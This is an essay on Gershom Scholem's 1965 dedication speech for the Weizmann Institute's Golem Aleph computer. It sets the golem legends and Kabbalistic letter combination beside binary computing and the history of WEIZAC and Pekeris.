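# Gershom Scholem's comparison of the golem and the computer in "The Golem of Prague and the Golem of Rehovot"

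## The legend, the computer and the speech of June 1965

"The Golem of Prague and the Golem of Rehovot" is a short speech by Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism. He gave it on 17 June 1965 at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, south of Tel Aviv. Scholem had proposed the computer's name, Golem Aleph ("Golem No. 1"). In Jewish tradition, a golem is a human figure of earth that letters or names of God bring to life. Scholem compared the computer with the best-known golem, which legend credits to Rabbi Judah Loew ben Bezalel of Prague (died 1609). In his main comparison, combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters animate the golem, while the computer does all its work with the symbols 0 and 1.

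Scholem (1897–1982) spent his career as a historian of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. By the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gershom Scholem*, he was a world-renowned scholar and a public intellectual in Israel, the United States and Germany.

Chaim Leib Pekeris (1908–1993), who was responsible for the computer, was an applied mathematician and geophysicist from Alytus, Lithuania. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Chaim Leib Pekeris*, he was teaching mathematics at his own high school by the age of 16. People around him urged him to become a Talmudic scholar and a rabbi, but he and his parents refused. He went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1925, earned a doctorate there in 1933 with a thesis on the heat balance of the atmosphere, and later worked at Princeton, where John von Neumann was building one of the first modern computers.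 When the institute in Rehovot asked Pekeris to found a department of applied mathematics, his one condition was that it also build a computer.

### The Prague legend

Mark Lilla's *Ignorance and Bliss* quotes the opening of the speech: "Once upon a time there was a great rabbi in Prague." The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* summarizes the story that followed. Rabbi Loew, known in Jewish tradition as the Maharal, builds a figure out of clay. He then puts the ineffable name of God into its mouth, and the golem comes to life. In Lilla's retelling, the rabbi also gives the golem the power of his own mind, a power that ultimately comes from God. The golem works for its master but cannot speak.

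The rabbi puts the golem to rest before each Sabbath, but one Friday he forgets. The golem grows and goes on a rampage while the rabbi is at prayer. When the news reaches the synagogue, he runs out into the street and tears the Name from the golem's mouth, leaving only a lump of clay.

The golem in this version has a single control, the Name in its mouth, without which it is only earth. The disaster begins with an oversight by its maker, who is still able to stop it, but only just.

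The legend is much younger than Rabbi Loew, its hero. He was a real philosopher and scholar, but Lüdicke writes in *Legendary Prague*, a chapter from the catalogue of the Jewish Museum Berlin's golem exhibition, that the rabbi probably never made a golem and that the story became attached to him only two hundred years after his death. The earliest evidence for the story that Shnayer Leiman, a historian of rabbinic literature, has found dates from 1836, 227 years after the rabbi died. Older golem stories are about other rabbis, notably Elijah of Chelm in Poland.

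Many readers know the Prague golem from a still later book, *Nifla'ot Maharal* ("The Wonders of the Maharal"), which Rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published in Piotrków in 1909. Rosenberg presented it as an old manuscript by a member of Rabbi Loew's family, but he had invented it himself. Leiman's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* discusses a more recent dispute among devout Jews, which began when a Brooklyn rabbi said that Rosenberg was the first to suggest that the Maharal had made a golem. An anonymous writer in a rabbinic journal answered with six "proofs" that the Maharal had made one. The evidence from 1836 shows that Rosenberg was not the first, but the rabbi's claim that no early Jewish book records the event is better supported.

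Rosenberg's book did more than any other to make the golem a protector of persecuted Jews. The National Library's summary of the speech includes this motif, but Scholem's comparison with the computer does not depend on it. He needed a servant that is activated by a name of God and can get out of control, which he found in the story of the forgotten Sabbath. The legend's late date does not weaken the speech either, since Scholem credited the golem to Jewish popular tradition and did not present it as a fact about the sixteenth century.

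### WEIZAC and Golem Aleph

Golem Aleph was the Weizmann Institute's second computer. Its predecessor, WEIZAC (Weizmann Automatic Computer), was the first computer in Israel and, according to the plaque text in the Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Milestones:WEIZAC Computer, 1955*, the first digital electronic computer built in the Middle East. The engineer Gerald Estrin, who had worked on von Neumann's machine at Princeton, came to Rehovot to lead the WEIZAC project and followed the Princeton drawings closely. Albert Einstein, who sat on the institute's advisory committee, at first doubted that the expense was sensible but gave way.

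Popular accounts, including those of the Weizmann Institute and the National Library, put the cost of WEIZAC at about $50,000, a fifth of the institute's annual budget. That is almost certainly too low. In *WEIZAC*, the historians Corry and Leviathan (2019) used the minutes of the institute's scientific committee to estimate the cost at about $350,000, more than a third of a $1 million budget. They also reproduce Estrin's March 1955 estimate of $48,000 for purchases abroad, $24,000 for local costs, and $140,000 to $220,000 for the magnetic-core memory. The popular figure may cover only the purchases abroad.

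WEIZAC ran its first program in October 1955. Once its core memory was working, in September 1956, it could hold 4,096 "words" (the units of data a computer handles in one step), four times as many as the Princeton computer. Each word had 40 binary digits, or bits, according to the Davidson Institute, the Weizmann Institute's educational arm, so the memory held about 20 kilobytes. Pekeris used it to calculate the lowest energy states of the helium atom to about ten significant figures, which required matrices of 1,000 rows by 1,000 columns. His group also calculated how the whole Earth should vibrate after a great earthquake, and observers at four laboratories detected such vibrations after the Chilean earthquakes of 1960. The group charted the tides of the world's oceans as well, and predicted a place in the Atlantic where the tide neither rises nor falls, which measurements later confirmed.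 WEIZAC delivered 46,151 hours of computation, according to The Institute, the newspaper of the engineers' association IEEE. The Weizmann Institute gives the machine's last day as 29 December 1963.

The new machine was not ready by then. In the meantime the institute used a CDC 1604, a commercial American computer it had received as a gift. Its engineers were adapting another American design, from Illinois, with transistors on printed circuits instead of WEIZAC's vacuum tubes.

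A Jewish Telegraphic Agency report from the day the machine went into use gives the fullest contemporary figures. The Golem had cost $800,000, more than twice the price of WEIZAC. It calculated to 19 decimal places, compared with 13 for the Illinois computer at the same speed. It could plot ocean tides and currents, which an American computer bought the year before for $1.1 million could not. Pekeris, who had trained as a meteorologist, was already talking of a "Super Golem" that would forecast the next day's weather.

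The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's first computer to be celebrated in Rehovot* (2006) adds that the first Golem handled words of 75 bits, a world record at the time. This is consistent with the figure of nineteen decimal digits, which take up about 63 bits. The remaining 12 would be enough for the sign and the exponent, which fixes the position of the decimal point.

This precision was useful to chemists and biologists as well as to researchers studying the tides. Corry and Leviathan describe how Ada Yonath, who began her doctorate at the institute in 1965, used the Golem and the CDC machine to work out the structure of collagen, the main protein of connective tissue. At the end of the 1960s, Arieh Warshel and Michael Levitt worked there on programs that computed the energies of molecules and the forces within them, when few places in the world could match the Golem's computing power. All three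 later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### How the machine got its name

"WEIZAC" was an acronym typical of the 1950s, which Pekeris made official in 1956 because the machine needed a name for use in scientific papers. Hebrew newspapers preferred "electronic brain". The name "Golem" came from outside the institute. According to the National Library, Scholem heard that the new computer was complete, contacted Pekeris and suggested calling it Golem Aleph. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name, which he did in the speech.

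Sources disagree about when the Golem began operating. The National Library says that the machine was completed in 1963 and that WEIZAC was shut down to make room for it. This cannot be right as it stands, because the institute would then not have needed a stopgap. Corry and Leviathan date the Golem's activation to 1965, although their book includes a photograph, dated 1964, of Pekeris, Estrin and two colleagues with the machine. The Jerusalem Post and The Institute both give 1964. Probably the computer was running in some form in 1964, then went into regular service and was formally dedicated in 1965.

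The name Golem was in print well before the ceremony. On 30 December 1963, the day after WEIZAC stopped, the newspaper Maariv ran a headline, reproduced in the National Library of Israel's *WEIZAC and GOLEM*, about preparations in Rehovot for the presentation of "Golem B". The "B" is puzzling because the computer later named Golem B became fully operational only in 1976, by Corry and Leviathan's account, and even the first Golem was unfinished in 1963. The newspaper may have been counting WEIZAC as the first golem, or someone may have made a mistake.

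The Jewish Telegraphic Agency also says in its undated report that the machine's nickname is the "Golem". The report dates from 1964 if the American computer bought "last year" is the CDC 1604, which arrived at the end of 1963. This inference is slightly awkward because the CDC 1604 was a gift to the institute, though a donor may have bought it.

The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, an excerpt from a book by Michael Rosen, gives a much shorter chronology, in which Scholem charmed the institute's chairman with the phrase "the Golem of Rehovoth" only weeks before June 1965 and the chairman invited him to speak as a result. Scholem may well have used the phrase that spring, but he can hardly have first thought of the name then, since Maariv had printed it nearly eighteen months earlier. Most likely, Scholem suggested the name during 1963, while the machine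 was still under construction, and Pekeris held him to his promise when it was ready to be dedicated. People at the institute may already have been calling their project a golem, in which case Scholem's part was to propose the full name and defend it. The research for this report found no letter between the two men that would settle the question.

The Golem was the second computer that the Weizmann Institute built. Rosen also calls it only the second that Israel had ever seen, but by June 1965 the country had already had WEIZAC, the CDC 1604, a Swedish-supplied WEGEMATIC that reached the institute in 1960 and that hardly anyone used, and SABRAC, which the Ministry of Defense completed in 1964. The army had also acquired an American machine. The Golem was not Israel's first computer either, though readers sometimes suppose so from the "No. 1" in its name.

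### The speech and its publication

At least one public figure in Israel had wondered before Scholem in what sense a computer resembled a mind. In January 1957 David Ben-Gurion, then prime minister, wrote to the physicist Amos de Shalit that he could not stop thinking about a conversation between them. He asked whether anyone could imagine a machine that would write the Book of Job or arrive at Darwin's theory. He thought the most sophisticated machine could perhaps carry out its builder's will, but no more. The letter, which Corry and Leviathan print, reads like an argument with a scientist whom Ben-Gurion suspected of underrating the human spirit. Scholem's task eight years later was easier, because he only had to justify a computer's name.

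Scholem gave the opening remarks at the dedication. After telling the legend, he compared the two golems by the symbols behind them, the energy that drives them, their looks, their growth and their ability to correct mistakes. He ended with a plea to the new golem and its creator.

Lilla mistakenly dates all this to 1969. The American monthly *Commentary* had already printed the speech in January 1966, about six months after the ceremony, with the town's name in the older spelling "Rehovoth". A German version, *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot* (1970), is on pages 77 to 86 of the second volume of Scholem's *Judaica*. The English text appeared again in 1971 in his collection *The Messianic Idea in Judaism*, on pages 335 to 340, alongside long scholarly essays on Jewish messianism and mysticism.

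## Hebrew letters and binary digits: how each golem is built

Scholem gave a computer a golem's name mainly because people build both from a small set of symbols, 22 Hebrew letters for the golem and two binary digits for the computer. They combine the symbols by fixed rules to make something that works for its maker. According to the National Library of Israel's account of the speech, the computer could process anything that people could translate into its two symbols.

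### Letter combination in Sefer Yetzirah

The idea that letters can create comes from Sefer Yetzirah, the "Book of Creation", a Hebrew text of only a few pages. Scholars date it anywhere from the second century to the sixth. In his 1970 lecture *The Name of God and the Linguistic Theory of the Kabbala*, Scholem preferred the second or third. In Sefer Yetzirah, God creates everything by 32 "paths of Wisdom", which consist of ten original numbers, called the sefirot, and the 22 letters, all consonants. The author hardly explains how the numbers relate to the letters.

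In *Sefer Yetzirah*, as translated in Sefaria's *The Golem*, God engraves and carves the letters, weighs and transmutes them, then combines them to form the soul of everything that exists or ever will. *Sefer Yetzirah* also places the letters on a sphere, which Scholem pictured as two concentric circles of letters that turn in opposite directions, so that every letter comes to face every other.

Each of the 22 letters can be paired with 21 others, which gives 462 pairs, but this counts aleph with bet and bet with aleph separately. Ignoring order leaves 231 pairs, the "doors" through which every created thing passes. On Scholem's reading, the author stopped at pairs because he thought that Hebrew roots had two consonants, where later grammarians found three. For him, the 231 pairs were therefore the raw material of the whole language, and the alphabet was the source of being as well as of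 speech.

For longer sequences, Sefer Yetzirah compares letters to stones and words to houses. Two stones build two houses, three build six, four build 24 and five build 120. Any of *n* different letters can come first, any of the remaining *n* − 1 can come second, and so on, so the number of orders is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, or *n*!. The three letters of *emet* ("truth"), for example, have six orders, one of which spells *atem*, the plural "you". God's name, YHWH, also has only three different consonants, and in the book God uses their six orders to seal the six directions of space.

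The 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, each used once, can be arranged in about 1.1 × 10²¹ orders. Listing them at a million per second would take about 36 million years, so a golem-maker had to know which combinations to use.

In *The Golem in Berlin*, Schäfer describes how the Hasidim of Ashkenaz, pietist mystics of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries who lived mainly in the Rhineland, left very long tables of letter permutations. They shaped a figure from soil that no one had worked before and recited the permutations over it. If they kept to the correct order, the golem was supposed to rise from the ground, and reciting everything in reverse was supposed to send it back. The Jewish Museum Berlin notes that some of these "recipes" came with wheels of letters and warnings that a small error could have grave consequences. An article in Sapir (2023) likens the commentaries on Sefer Yetzirah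 to a programmer's manual.

### Two symbols instead of 22

A binary digit has two possible values, so *n* digits can form 2ⁿ different strings. Four digits give 16 strings, too few for the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Five give 32, which is enough for the letters and leaves ten strings unused. By coincidence, there are also ten sefirot, so five binary digits could label all 32 paths of Wisdom with none left over.

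As an example, number the letters from 1 in alphabetical order and write each number in binary, where the five places are worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The word *emet* consists of aleph, mem and tav:

| Letter | Place in the alphabet | As a sum | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| aleph | 1 | 1 | 00001 |
| mem | 13 | 8 + 4 + 1 | 01101 |
| tav | 22 | 16 + 4 + 2 | 10110 |

*Emet* is then 00001 01101 10110. Removing the aleph leaves 01101 10110, which reads *met*, "dead". This numbering is only an illustration. The traditional values of Hebrew letters as numerals (mem is 40 and tav 400) would give different strings, and engineers can choose any code as long as they use it consistently.

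The rules for combining binary digits are built into the computer's circuits. To add two digits, a circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and if both are 1 it outputs 0 and carries 1 to the next place. A row of such circuits, each of which also takes in the carry from its neighbour, can add whole numbers. Given mem and aleph, 01101 and 00001, it would produce 01110, the code for nun, the fourteenth letter. This is correct as arithmetic, since 13 + 1 = 14, but it means nothing in Hebrew. The circuit works the same way whether the programmer intended the strings as numbers or as letters.

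Letter combination, by contrast, only puts letters next to each other or changes their order. In both systems, though, the order matters a great deal. The Conversation's *From ancient Jewish texts to androids to AI* bases its own comparison of Jewish mysticism and computing on this point, using the androids of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. The simplest and the most advanced of these androids consist of the same ones and zeros and differ only in their sequence.

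Scholem joked about the difference in numbers. The old Kabbalists, he supposed, "would have been glad to learn of this simplification of their own system", and he added, "This is progress." He was treating a mystical doctrine as if it were an engineering design with twenty unnecessary parts. For an engineer, going from 22 symbols to two really is a simplification, although it lengthens *emet* from three symbols to fifteen. Engineers readily accept longer strings because a switch with two positions is much easier to build reliably than one with 22.

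The Kabbalists would probably not have been glad to see the Hebrew letters replaced by two all-purpose symbols. As Scholem explained in 1970, they believed that God created the world and revealed himself in Hebrew. Nahmanides, the most authoritative of the early Spanish Kabbalists, thought the letters themselves sacred. He taught that the whole Torah consists of names of God, and on his view this was why a single missing or extra letter makes a Torah scroll unfit for use in the synagogue.

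Nahmanides, however, offers a closer parallel to binary code than the one in the joke. He held that the original Torah was written without gaps between the words, so a reader could divide it into either the familiar stories and commandments or a series of divine names. Binary digits have the same ambiguity, since the string 000010110110110 spells *emet* only if the reader knows to divide it after every fifth digit.

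### The golem that erased a letter

The change from *emet* to *met* comes from a medieval tale about the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira. Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism who reexamined the texts Scholem had studied and added many more, regards the tale as part of a late midrash (a rabbinic work that retells and expands the Bible) from between the eighth and eleventh centuries.

In the version Idel translates in *Golems and God*, Ben Sira wants to study Sefer Yetzirah alone, but a heavenly voice tells him that two are better than one. He goes to Jeremiah, and after they study together for three years, a man comes into being. His forehead bears the words *YHWH Elohim emet*, "the Lord God is truth", from the Book of Jeremiah, and he uses a knife in his hand to erase the aleph. When Jeremiah asks why, the man answers with a parable about a wise builder whom people made their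 king but deserted once others had learned his trade. He warns that people will likewise desert God for Jeremiah and Ben Sira if the two can create a man as God did. They ask what they should do, and the man tells them to "turn backward". He then becomes dust and ashes.

A later version from the circle of Judah the Pious, a leader of the Hasidim of Ashkenaz, gives explicit instructions for destroying the golem, which are to reverse the combination of letters and erase the aleph. In a Kabbalistic text of the mid-thirteenth century, the parable has changed, and an architect's former pupils charge six groats for work that he did for a thaler.

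Scholem read the altered inscription as "God is dead", a phrase that would predate Nietzsche's by some centuries. Idel instead takes the three words on the forehead as three names of God, which do not form a sentence. He also points out that the builder in the parable loses his followers but does not die. On his reading, only the golem is dead. This fits the midrash better, since the golem does turn to dust. Scholem's reading gets some support from the thirteenth-century text, where Jeremiah tears his garment when he sees the erasure. Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, explains that Jeremiah does this because the inscription has become a blasphemy. But tearing one's clothes is also a Jewish sign of mourning, so the gesture does not settle the question.

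Scholem probably told this tale in Rehovot. The National Library's summary of the English speech omits it, but Collet reports it, along with the Prague legend, from a French edition of 1974. A short summary is more likely to omit an episode than a translator is to add one. Collet mistakenly places the tale in Sefer Yetzirah itself, but it comes from the later literature about the book.

The tale suits the comparison with a computer because the loss of one symbol changes the meaning of the whole inscription. Jeremiah's golem is also unusual because it speaks and reasons, and it uses both to argue against its own existence. According to the encyclopedia entry in the Jewish Virtual Library, several sources say golems cannot speak because they have no intellectual soul, though others disagree.

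### The Name and electricity

Scholem's second parallel was that both golems need energy. The ineffable name of God supplies it to the golem of Prague, and electricity supplies it to the golem of Rehovot. The comparison fits his description of how later Jewish tradition understood the Name, as a concentration of divine power that can do different things depending on how its parts are combined. He found no such magical idea in the Hebrew Bible. It entered Judaism later, in the same centuries that the Name became too holy to pronounce.

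The parallel is strongest in how the two are switched on and off. In the Prague legend, as Collet retells it from Scholem, the Name is on a slip of paper, and the golem lies motionless whenever the slip is out of its mouth, just as a computer is inert without current.

Electricity does only part of what the Name does, because it supplies energy but no instructions. A computer needs both to do anything useful, and an engineer has to provide them separately. For a Kabbalist, the Name is both a piece of writing and a force, so Scholem could treat it as a product of letter combination and also as a source of energy.

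In the legend, the rabbi's mind also helps to animate the golem. Its closest counterpart in a computer is the thought that designers and programmers put into the machine, rather than electricity.

### Two golem traditions in one comparison

In the Prague legend, the golem is animated by the name YHWH, which uses only a few of the 22 Hebrew letters. The tables of letter permutations belong to rituals from several centuries earlier. The National Library's summary connects the two with the statement that the combined letters "took shape as the name of God". According to Collet, Scholem's rabbi also writes *emet* on the golem's forehead, a detail from the Jeremiah tale.

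Scholem knew the difference between these traditions well. He had been working on the golem since 1933, and his central study, "The Idea of the Golem", began as a lecture in 1955. In the introduction to *Golem*, Idel credits Scholem with showing how a theme from magic and mysticism passed into popular legend. Scholem thought the medieval golem was above all a means to a mystical experience. Its makers dissolved it as soon as it was complete, and he called its purpose "purely psychic" (quoted in *Brave New Golems*, Jewish Review of Books). Schäfer likewise finds no practical use for it.

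The medieval rituals involve letter combinations but no servant, while the Prague legend has a servant and very little letter combination. The computer in Rehovot had both a code and a job to do. No single golem in the older sources matches it very well, and Scholem made one that did by combining the two traditions. That seems a reasonable liberty in a short dedication speech, though a reader who took the speech for a history of the golem would be misled.

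Idel's disagreements with Scholem, including one about dates, also bear on the comparison. Scholem mostly treated the making of golems as a late, magical interpretation of Sefer Yetzirah, and placed the oldest instructions in the work of Eleazar of Worms in the early thirteenth century, although Idel finds him wavering. The older midrash about Jeremiah already describes scholars making a man with the help of the book.

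Scholem wrote of a golem "ritual", but Idel prefers "technique", partly because Jewish ritual is obligatory or at least desirable, whereas no one was ever required to make a golem. "Technique" also suits a computer better.

More importantly, Scholem and Idel disagree about where the power to make a golem lies. Scholem says a man who makes one is "in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam", and that human creative power confronts God's. Idel answers that in most Jewish sources the power is in the linguistic recipe and hardly at all in the person who uses it. His best evidence is the midrash in which God looks into Sefer Yetzirah while building the world, like a builder with a book of plans. If Idel is right, Scholem's analogy is stronger than his own scholarship would make it, because the recipe is close to what programmers mean by a program. It exists before the work begins and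 produces the same result for anyone who follows it correctly.

Unlike a computer program, however, the recipe depends on the righteousness and knowledge of the person using it. In the Talmud, as Schäfer relates, only a person entirely free of sin could create a world, and the Hasidim of Ashkenaz believed they were righteous enough. The midrash requires two scholars and three years of study. One pair celebrated the end of their studies by slaughtering a calf they had created, then forgot everything and had to study for another three years.

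### Where the symbols get their power

Both systems build many things from a few symbols, and to that extent Scholem's comparison is sound. It is weaker on why the symbols have any effect. According to Scholem, Sefer Yetzirah teaches that every created thing has a linguistic essence, a combination of letters. The book assigns letters to the planets, the signs of the zodiac, the days of the week and the organs of the body. In this view, anyone who rearranges the letters is working on the things themselves.

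The symbols 0 and 1 are arbitrary names that engineers give to two physical states, such as a high and a low voltage. If the engineers in Rehovot had swapped the two names and redescribed every circuit to match, the currents would have flowed as before and the machine would have calculated the same tides. The doctrine of Sefer Yetzirah, by contrast, implies that God could not have swapped aleph and tav without making a different world. A string such as 01101 also has no effect when written on paper, only when it is a pattern of voltages in a circuit directed by a program.

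A defender of the analogy could reply that Hebrew letters on a page do not move anything either. Someone has to recite them over the clay in the right order, a point that Idel, who emphasizes technique, makes more forcefully than Scholem did. This makes the two cases more alike, but the mystic's procedure still draws on a power he believes the letters already have, whereas the engineer's has to supply everything because the digits have no power of their own.

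Another difference is that anyone can undo a rearrangement of letters by retracing the steps, so it made sense for the Hasidim of Ashkenaz to unmake a golem by reciting the permutations in reverse. Most computation cannot be undone this way, because different inputs can give the same result. The binary sum 01110 (14), for example, could come from 13 and 1 or from 12 and 2.

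## Pekeris as a modern Rabbi Loew, and the humour of the speech

Letters and binary digits do nothing until someone puts them to work. In Prague, Rabbi Loew, the city's most famous rabbi, did this. Scholem gave Pekeris the same role in Rehovot, although Pekeris had refused as a boy to become a rabbi. Scholem addressed the last words of his speech, as the National Library of Israel quotes them, to "the Golem and its creator".

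People pictured Rabbi Loew as an engineer long before computers existed. Cathy Gelbin, a scholar of film and Jewish culture, traces the idea in her article *The Golem* (2021) to Leopold Weisel, a Bohemian-Jewish physician and folklorist. In a Prague collection of 1846, Weisel described the rabbi as "a skilled mechanic who made himself an automaton".

Rabbi Loew remains responsible for the golem long after making it. He has to put it to rest every Friday, and in Collet's retelling, nobody else in the ghetto knows how to stop it when he forgets. Scholem applied this side of the legend to Pekeris at the end of his speech.

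In other respects Pekeris fits the part only loosely. Corry and Leviathan call him the driving force behind WEIZAC, but Estrin was its chief engineer and a team built it. They also credit Pekeris with the prudence to use proven technology and leave invention to others, which doesn't fit the role of a golem's maker. He did take an interest in how people used his work. In 1954 he strongly opposed any censorship of the institute's scientific results, and he was reluctant to give Ministry of Defense staff time on WEIZAC. He may have objected to military work on principle, or wanted to keep scarce computing hours for his own department.

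### Rabbi Loew's heirs

According to Collet, Scholem also presented two Jewish mathematicians, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, as spiritual descendants of Rabbi Loew. In his English wording, which the Washington Examiner quotes, the two had contributed "more than anyone else to the magic that has produced the modern Golem".

For von Neumann this is close to the truth, since the builders of WEIZAC worked from the drawings of his Princeton machine. It is less true of Wiener. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system adjusts its actions according to their effects, as a thermostat turns off a heater once the room is warm. But Wiener was a theorist, and Collet writes that he never put his theories into practice and did not really believe that machines would have an intelligence of their own. Her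 list of the computer's other parents includes Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace, Konrad Zuse, Alan Turing, John Eckert and John Mauchly. Several of them did more than Wiener to create the computer, but Scholem was choosing ancestors for a Jewish golem.

A third scientist, Theodore von Kármán, claimed descent from Rabbi Loew. Von Kármán was a Hungarian-born pioneer of aerodynamics who advised the young von Neumann on his studies. According to Collet, he was a direct descendant of the rabbi, was very proud of it, and saw his ancestor as the first genius of applied mathematics because he thought Kabbalah and number theory were similar disciplines. Collet probably took this from the speech, where the idea of a rabbi founding applied mathematics would have fit well.

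She offers no genealogy, so the descent is best treated as a family tradition, though it is not far-fetched. Leiman mentions a son-in-law, Isaac Katz, so Rabbi Loew had at least one married daughter, and a family can leave a great many descendants in the 272 years between the rabbi's death and von Kármán's birth. For the same reason, the descent would be a fairly ordinary distinction even if someone proved it, and proof would not make it any more likely that the rabbi had built a golem.

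Wiener's own family tradition claimed descent from a different rabbi, the medieval philosopher Moses Maimonides. When Wiener was fifteen and already at university, he heard one of his teachers mention this ancestry. His father confirmed that the family told this story but doubted that it was true. Wiener also learned that day that he was Jewish, which his parents had deliberately kept from him. Collet says that Wiener, as an adult, liked to present himself as a spiritual descendant of Rabbi Loew, so he had already chosen the ancestor Scholem gave him.

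### Beauty and size

Scholem thought the new golem could "well compete with the Golem of Prague", a phrase Gelbin quotes, and he made the rest of his comparison as if judging a contest.

The old golem was better looking than the computer because it had the shape of a man. Scholem said of the machine that "external beauty has been denied to him," as if consoling the parents of a plain child. He hoped that people would learn in due time what "spiritual beauties lurk inside". "Lurk" is an odd verb for beauties because it usually suggests something sinister, and it is an early sign that the compliments in this speech should be read with care.

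Wiener would not have conceded even this point. He distinguished between a pictorial image, which looks like the original, and an operative image, which behaves like it. In Collet's account, his example was Pygmalion's statue, which is only a pictorial image of a woman until Aphrodite brings it to life. By that standard, a computer resembles its makers in what it does, regardless of how its cabinets look.

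The computer had the advantage over the golem in size. The golem of Prague swelled up in its rage, whereas Scholem expected computers to shrink as engineers improved them. He was right, since WEIZAC took up the space of a large auditorium, according to the National Library of Israel, and far more powerful computers now fit in a hand.

In the older stories, though, growth matters because it makes the golem harder to stop. Gelbin summarizes a letter by the German poet Christoph Arnold, published in 1674, about the golem of Rabbi Elijah of Chelm. This golem starts out very small and grows a little every day. It wears an amulet with the word *emet*, and its maker can stop it by removing the aleph. By the time Rabbi Elijah tries, the golem is so tall that he cannot easily reach the amulet, and when he does stop it, it falls on him and crushes him.

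Scholem's point about size is correct and funny, though it doesn't reduce the danger in the legend. A computer that gets smaller will not crush anyone, but its power might still make it hard to control. Computers were growing more powerful as their cabinets shrank, and Pekeris wanted even more power, as his plan for a "Super Golem" in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report shows.

### Correcting mistakes

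Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes. The new golem seemed able, "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself", so he congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on being "more successful than the ancient ones".

"Seems" and "in some ways" are sensible qualifications. A stored-program computer such as the Golem keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a program can overwrite its own instructions. Programmers of the early Princeton-type machines constantly had programs change the address inside an instruction, so that a few instructions could work through a long list of numbers. This is self-modification but not learning, which also requires a measure of the program's own error and a rule for reducing it.

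Suppose, for example, that a program predicts the height of a tide by taking a number *x*, calculated from the positions of the moon and sun, and multiplying it by a stored weight *w*. If *x* is 3 and *w* is 2, it predicts 6 metres. The tide gauge then reads 7.5 metres, an error of 1.5. The programmer has included a rule for changing the weight after each reading:

new *w* = old *w* + 0.1 × error × *x*

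The weight therefore rises by 0.1 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.45, to 2.45. The next time *x* is 3, the program predicts 7.35 metres. If the gauge reads 7.5 again, the weight rises to 2.495 and the following prediction is 7.485. Two corrections have reduced the error from 1.5 metres to 15 millimetres without anyone editing the program.

Wiener understood learning in machines in much this way. Collet summarises it as trial and error, with reinforcement of whatever brings the machine closer to its goal. Much more elaborate learning programs already existed. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had published his work on a checkers program that adjusted the weights it used to judge positions, and he concluded that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it.

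So Scholem's claim was fair for computers of the time, whether or not anyone in Rehovot was using the Golem for this. But the tide program improves only one number, *w*. A person chose the formula, the correction rule and the definition of an error. If the tide at that port also depends on the wind, which the formula leaves out, the program will keep adjusting *w* and making errors, because it has no way to identify the wind as the cause.

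The ability to learn would not have made the golem of Prague much safer. The rabbi made the mistake in the legend, and a golem that could learn would still have needed someone to tell it that wrecking the ghetto was an error. Collet reports that Wiener likewise thought machines would do exactly what people had designed them to do, whether or not they could learn, and that people therefore could not hand over their responsibility to them.

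### Speech and independent intelligence

Scholem's last comparison favoured neither golem. In Collet's paraphrase, he found both sadly deficient in speech and in the spontaneity of intelligence that speech is a sign of. Speech in his sense required a mind that could begin a thought of its own, and both golems acted only on orders. He evidently did not mean the production of sounds or printed words, since a computer could already print its results.

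The lack of language is stranger in the old golem, because a written name gave it life. The computer was similar, since only people understood the code inside it.

Ben-Gurion had set much the same test in his letter of 1957. His examples, which Corry and Leviathan print, included two machines that would exchange letters like Spinoza's about art, philosophy and science. Ben-Gurion was sure that the human spirit differed in essence from any mechanical process. Scholem's verdict was milder, at least in Collet's paraphrase. He said the machine in front of him lacked the ability, but did not say that every future machine must lack it.

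### The institute for demonology

Near the end of the speech, Scholem said he had complained all his life that the Weizmann Institute had not found the money for the "Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic" he had long proposed to set up there. The Weizmann Institute, he said, had preferred "what they call Applied Mathematics and its sinister possibilities" to his "more direct magical approach".

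Much of the humour comes from how well Scholem imitates a professor who has lost a fight over funding. He takes the word "experimental" from the natural sciences and applies it to demonology, as if demons could be studied in a laboratory. Scholem studied magic as a historian and did not practise it, but here he poses as a rival practitioner whose methods the administrators have unwisely passed over. The grievance also had a little truth in it. The Weizmann Institute had no faculty of humanities, as Corry and Leviathan note, so it had no place for a historian of Kabbalah. It was also more open to applied science than the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, where Scholem taught.

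Scholem then swaps the reputations of the two subjects by applying the word "sinister" to applied mathematics rather than to demonology, where a listener would expect it. The phrase "what they call" makes the name of Pekeris's department sound like a cover story. He adds that those at the institute who chose Pekeris over him did not know "what they were letting themselves in for".

Elsewhere the jokes depend on the same exchange of vocabulary. Scholem calls engineers "modern Kabbalists" and computer science "magic", and he calls the golem "Rabbi Loew's robot". The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which manufactured workers revolt and kill their masters. Gelbin quotes Čapek's description of the robot as "the Golem made flesh by mass production", a comparison Scholem reverses by calling the golem a robot.

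The mock congratulations are funny for a slightly different reason. Scholem treats engineers and mystics as colleagues on a single research programme in which the engineers have pulled ahead. He knew well that no Kabbalist was trying to build a tide calculator, and the engineers had never set out to compete with the Kabbalists.

### A joke with a warning in it

After complaining about funding, Scholem resigned himself and said to the golem and its creator, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". He then said "Shalom", which is Hebrew for both "goodbye" and "peace".

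The request has a serious counterpart elsewhere in the speech. The Washington Examiner quotes Scholem's description of the golem as a creature that its creator controls but that "may have a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control and develop destructive potentialities". He uses similar language in the comic ending, where "destructive potentialities" become the "sinister possibilities" of applied mathematics, and the golem is again about to "develop" and might again destroy. Scholem may not have planned every echo, but he asks the new golem not to do what he had said golems may tend to do, so the ending is hard to dismiss as a pleasantry.

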